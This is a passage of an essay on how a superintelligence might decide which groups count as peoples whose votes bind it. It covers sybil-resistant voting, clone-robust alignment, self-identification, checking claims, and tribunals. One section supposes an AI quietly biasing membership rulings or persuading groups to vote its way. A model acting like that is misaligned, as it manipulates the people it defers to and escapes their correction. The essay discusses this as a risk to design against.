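This objection is weakest against additions that a people cannot enlarge by splitting. Compensation for lost members, for example, could be a fixed amount. If one of the ten peoples of 100 gets an extra weight of 50 because of a massacre, it has 150 out of 1,050, or 14.3%, and if it split in two, the halves would still have 14.3% between them. Control over a valley is likewise limited by the valley's size. Equal weight for every people in every decision is the easiest addition to exploit by splitting, and it is also the hardest to justify.

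Compensation still attracts invented massacres, and territory attracts invented ancestors. Removing the reward for splitting does not remove the need to judge claims.

### Voting without checking identities

If a voting rule could make false claims harmless, nobody would have to judge which claims are true. Researchers have looked for such rules because people can register several times in online votes. They call a rule "false-name-proof" if nobody gains by voting under extra names.

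Bonifacio and Fioravanti (2025), in *On voting rules satisfying false-name-proofness and participation*, show how much protection against false names restricts a voting rule. They require that nobody can gain by repeating their vote under other names, or do worse by voting than by staying at home. Suppose a second voter arrives with the same preferences as the first, and the result changes. If they like the change, the first voter could have produced it alone by using a false name. If they dislike it, the second voter would have done better by staying at home. The two requirements rule out both cases, so the second voter can't change the result.

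If this holds for one extra voter, it holds for the next, so ninety-nine peoples that want a forest kept and one that wants it cut must produce the same result as one people on each side. The result can depend on which views are held, but not on how many peoples hold each one. Bonifacio and Fioravanti also prove that such a rule can't treat all the options alike. With one voter on each side, the votes can't break the tie, so the rule must favour an option in advance. "Keep the forest unless everyone wants it cut" is such a rule, and it gives every participant a veto.

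A less drastic approach tolerates some fake voters, known as "sybils". *Reality-Aware Social Choice* (2017) describes work by Shahaf and colleagues that favors the status quo over change. The aim is to prevent sybils from forcing a change that genuine voters oppose, while still letting genuine voters make changes that sybils resist. Both are possible only while sybils make up less than about a third of voters.

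A limit of a third on fake voters could come from requiring that any change have the support of a majority of genuine voters, and that genuine voters be able to pass a change without the fakes. If 20 of 100 voters are fake, a threshold of more than 60 votes meets both conditions. A change that passes must have the support of more than 40 of the 80 genuine voters, and 61 genuine voters can pass one by themselves. If 34 are fake, ensuring a genuine majority requires more than 67 votes, which the 66 genuine voters cannot reach by themselves.

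Such a rule is a problem for Indigenous peoples because it starts from the present situation. The Tarrin lost most of their valley, so a rule that protects the status quo protects the people who hold that land now.

Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, study another kind of duplicate. They found that adding near-copies of an answer can change the scores an AI learns for other answers. Their solution gives less weight to answers that resemble others. For example, if possible answers are points on a line from 0 to 1, and the two candidates are at 0.2 and 0.8, each is the nearest candidate to half the line and gets half the weight. If somebody adds a near-copy at 0.21, the two similar answers get 20.5% and 30%, and the one at 0.8 keeps 49.5%. In a test on answers written and judged by language models, near-copies changed the results much less with this method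 than with the standard one.

This protects against duplicate answers, but not against duplicate voters or divided peoples. A superintelligence could borrow the idea by giving less weight to peoples that resemble each other, so that two halves of the River Nation would share roughly one people's weight. But two genuine peoples who agree because a mine threatens them both would also lose weight, just when their agreement mattered. Halpern and colleagues note that the guarantee depends on first deciding when two answers are close. For peoples, that decision is the whole dispute, because anyone who chooses a measure that places the northern and southern Halvek close together has already decided that they are nearly one people.

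### The case for taking a group's word

A superintelligence that decides who is a people also decides whose choices bind it. Suppose ten peoples with equal votes consider its plan for a dam, and six oppose it. If the superintelligence then rules that three of the six aren't peoples, the plan passes by four votes to three. The superintelligence would still be deferring to peoples, but only to those it had chosen. States with land at stake have the same conflict of interest.

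A superintelligence could bias decisions about membership without lying. It might examine its opponents' histories a little more closely than its supporters', or prefer a definition of "people" that happens to suit its plans. Anyone trying to detect the bias would need to understand the evidence as well as it does.

Courts or other bodies can usually review the decisions of human verifiers. Federal courts made the Department of the Interior reconsider its ban on repeat petitions, and a UN committee found against Finland. These checks are often weak, as the Ogiek's experience shows, but they give a rejected group a place to appeal and a public finding to cite. A superintelligence might have no institution above it that could understand its reasoning or force it to change a decision.

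If a superintelligence had the last word on membership, a people wrongly excluded could stay excluded forever. Congress could recognise the Little Shell Chippewa because the department that had refused them did not have the last word. A people excluded under a superintelligence would have no weight in any later vote on the membership rule, and a correction would come too late if the superintelligence had already flooded their valley. Yudkowsky wanted a design that could replace itself, and he warned against starting with irreversible steps.

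These arguments are good, but they prove less than they seem to. Self-identification protects against little besides a biased refusal to recognise a group. It would not restrain a superintelligence that wanted to manipulate the result, because the superintelligence could persuade a thousand neighbourhoods to declare themselves peoples and vote its way. Wrongly including a group could also be permanent, since a group with a veto could block any reform that would take that veto away.

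### The case for checking

Under pure self-identification, a claim is easy to make and nobody can reject it. False claims then reduce the weight given to genuine peoples. If ninety invented peoples join ten real ones under equal weighting, each real people's share drops from 10% to 1%, and the combined share of all ten drops from 100% to 10%.

More than influence over decisions could be at stake. Baum imagines a country that has built a powerful AI to follow the values of everyone alive. A rival kills that country's population so that the AI will follow the rival's values instead. He also mentions milder methods, such as forced assimilation, policies on who has children, and copying AI software in large numbers if AIs count too. Inventing a people is much easier than any of these and would seem harmless to many who took part.

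A superintelligence might be good at detecting invented claims, and much faster than the officials who kept the Shinnecock waiting for decades. It could read the surviving land registers, church books, court files and newspapers in every language involved, and notice within minutes that a document names a county that did not exist when the document was supposedly written. It could also search for evidence in a claimant's favour. Many claims have failed because the groups making them lacked genealogists and lawyers, so less expensive checking could reduce false exclusion as well as false inclusion.

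But many of the official archives would be as misleading as Virginia's racial records. Reading a million such records does not correct a bias they all share unless the reader knows why officials wrote them and gives weight to what the people themselves remember.

A single examiner also repeats its mistakes. If a hundred courts judge oral history, some will undervalue it and others won't, and a rejected people can point to a better decision elsewhere. A superintelligence that undervalued oral history would do so in every case. Even a low error rate would be dangerous if the errors fell on the same kind of people, such as herders who left few written records.

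### What more facts would not settle

A superintelligence might find Daniel's great-grandmother in a baptism register and prove that she was Tarrin. That would establish the descent he claims, but he still would not be a member, because the elders have not accepted him. The *Mabo* test requires an act of recognition by the elders, which research cannot discover before it happens.

The superintelligence should show the elders the register and wait for their answer, even if it predicts that they would accept Daniel. Yudkowsky's approach suggests that the prediction might be enough, just as it might be enough to know that Fred would choose box B if he knew where the diamond was. But Fred wants the diamond, and the box is only a means of getting it, whereas accepting a new member creates a relationship with duties on both sides. In that respect membership is more like marriage, which requires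 people to actually agree, however correctly someone predicts that they would.

Extrapolation also poses a risk to peoples who want to stay distinct. A superintelligence that assumes peoples gradually merge could conclude that the Tarrin don't really want to be Tarrin. Yudkowsky would ask what humans would want if they "had grown up farther together". His example, Fred, is a hunter-gatherer whose wiser future self has rejected many of his people's beliefs. The method is meant to correct errors through shared learning, and it would apply to everyone, not only to hunter-gatherers. Still, a government official in 1957 could have defended Convention 107 in similar words.

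Some disputes, like the one over the Rehoboth Basters, are about the criteria, not the facts. Others have no settled fact to find, as when half of the Halvek feel they are one people and half feel they are two. A superintelligence can report such a division accurately, but that would not settle which side it should follow.

This suggests that a superintelligence should normally take a people's word on who belongs to it, and intervene only against arbitrary or discriminatory decisions. When the question is whether a group is a people, the superintelligence can check dates, land and ancestry, but someone else has to choose the criteria.

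Checking also intrudes on privacy. To test a claim of descent, the superintelligence might want DNA, adoption files and family letters, and one person's DNA reveals a good deal about relatives who never agreed to a test. To test a claim of distinct culture, it might want to observe ceremonies that a people keeps from outsiders. Yudkowsky mentions a complete readout of a person's brain as one possible way to work out what that person wants, but a people should not have to submit its members to such readouts to keep its river.

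A complete register of peoples and their members would be dangerous, especially if influence depended on it. In the scenario that Baum fears, an attacker could use it to identify whom to kill. A superintelligence could reduce the danger by using the least intrusive evidence that settles a claim, reporting only its conclusion and deleting the evidence. Claimants would have to trust that it had done so.

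### Mixed designs

No single judge looks safe, so a sensible design would divide the work among several. One option is presumptive acceptance with peer challenge, where a group counts as a people when it says so unless another people objects with evidence. In the UN Working Group, claims went unchallenged under this method when nobody from the region was in the room. A superintelligence could notify every neighbouring people in its own language and pay for that people's research. But if every people has equal weight, adding an eleventh cuts each existing share from 10% to 9.1%, which would give established peoples a reason to object to genuine newcomers. Weighting by headcount removes that reason, because the newcomers are already counted as individuals.

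Contested claims could go to human tribunals whose rulings bind the superintelligence, even when it thinks they are wrong. It could collect evidence for both sides but not vote. Yudkowsky considered a related safeguard, a "Last Judge" who would review the predicted outcome and approve or stop it. Tribunals from different regions would be less likely to all make the same mistake. Some of their members would have to come from peoples whose status nobody disputes, which brings back the problem of choosing a seed. Because the superintelligence might be able to persuade the tribunals of almost anything, each side should have its own investigators, and the tribunals should hear claimants in person.

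Waiting periods are a weaker protection. If a group's claim carries weight only after ten years, organisers who want to win next month's vote will not bother making one. But a group that expects to keep the status for a century loses only a tenth of the benefit by waiting, so patient claimants would still come forward. A genuine people could also lose its land while it waits, unless the superintelligence puts off any irreversible decision until the claim is settled. Ten years might be a very long delay if a superintelligence were changing the world rapidly.

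Rights tied to specific injustices are more promising. The superintelligence would ask who took the valley, from whom, and what would repair the loss, rather than whether the Tarrin deserve extra weight in general. Historical records can help it find the answers, and a group would gain nothing by splitting. The River Nation could point to no loss. This approach follows Barume's idea of Indigenous status as a claim for redress, and it would answer part of Baum's objection to counting only the living. But a people that had escaped conquest until now would have no injustice to cite, even though a superintelligence might be the greatest threat it had ever faced.

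For that reason, some protection should not depend on a claim. Whatever a settled community calls itself, the superintelligence could refuse to evict it, to destroy the place it depends on for its living, or to break up its language and institutions, unless the community consents. Peoples in isolation need this protection most because they cannot safely make a claim. Yudkowsky prefers making it easier to block an action than to take one, which would also favor this protection, although he did not apply the idea to peoples.

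Such protection has to be narrow, or the residents of any street could block a railway. If it covers only severe and irreversible harm, the River Nation would have it too. That would do little damage, because forty families shouldn't lose their homes without good reason either. A false claim would gain them nothing they didn't already have. The Tarrin could keep what remains of their valley without proving who they are, and would have to prove their history only to recover the part they lost.
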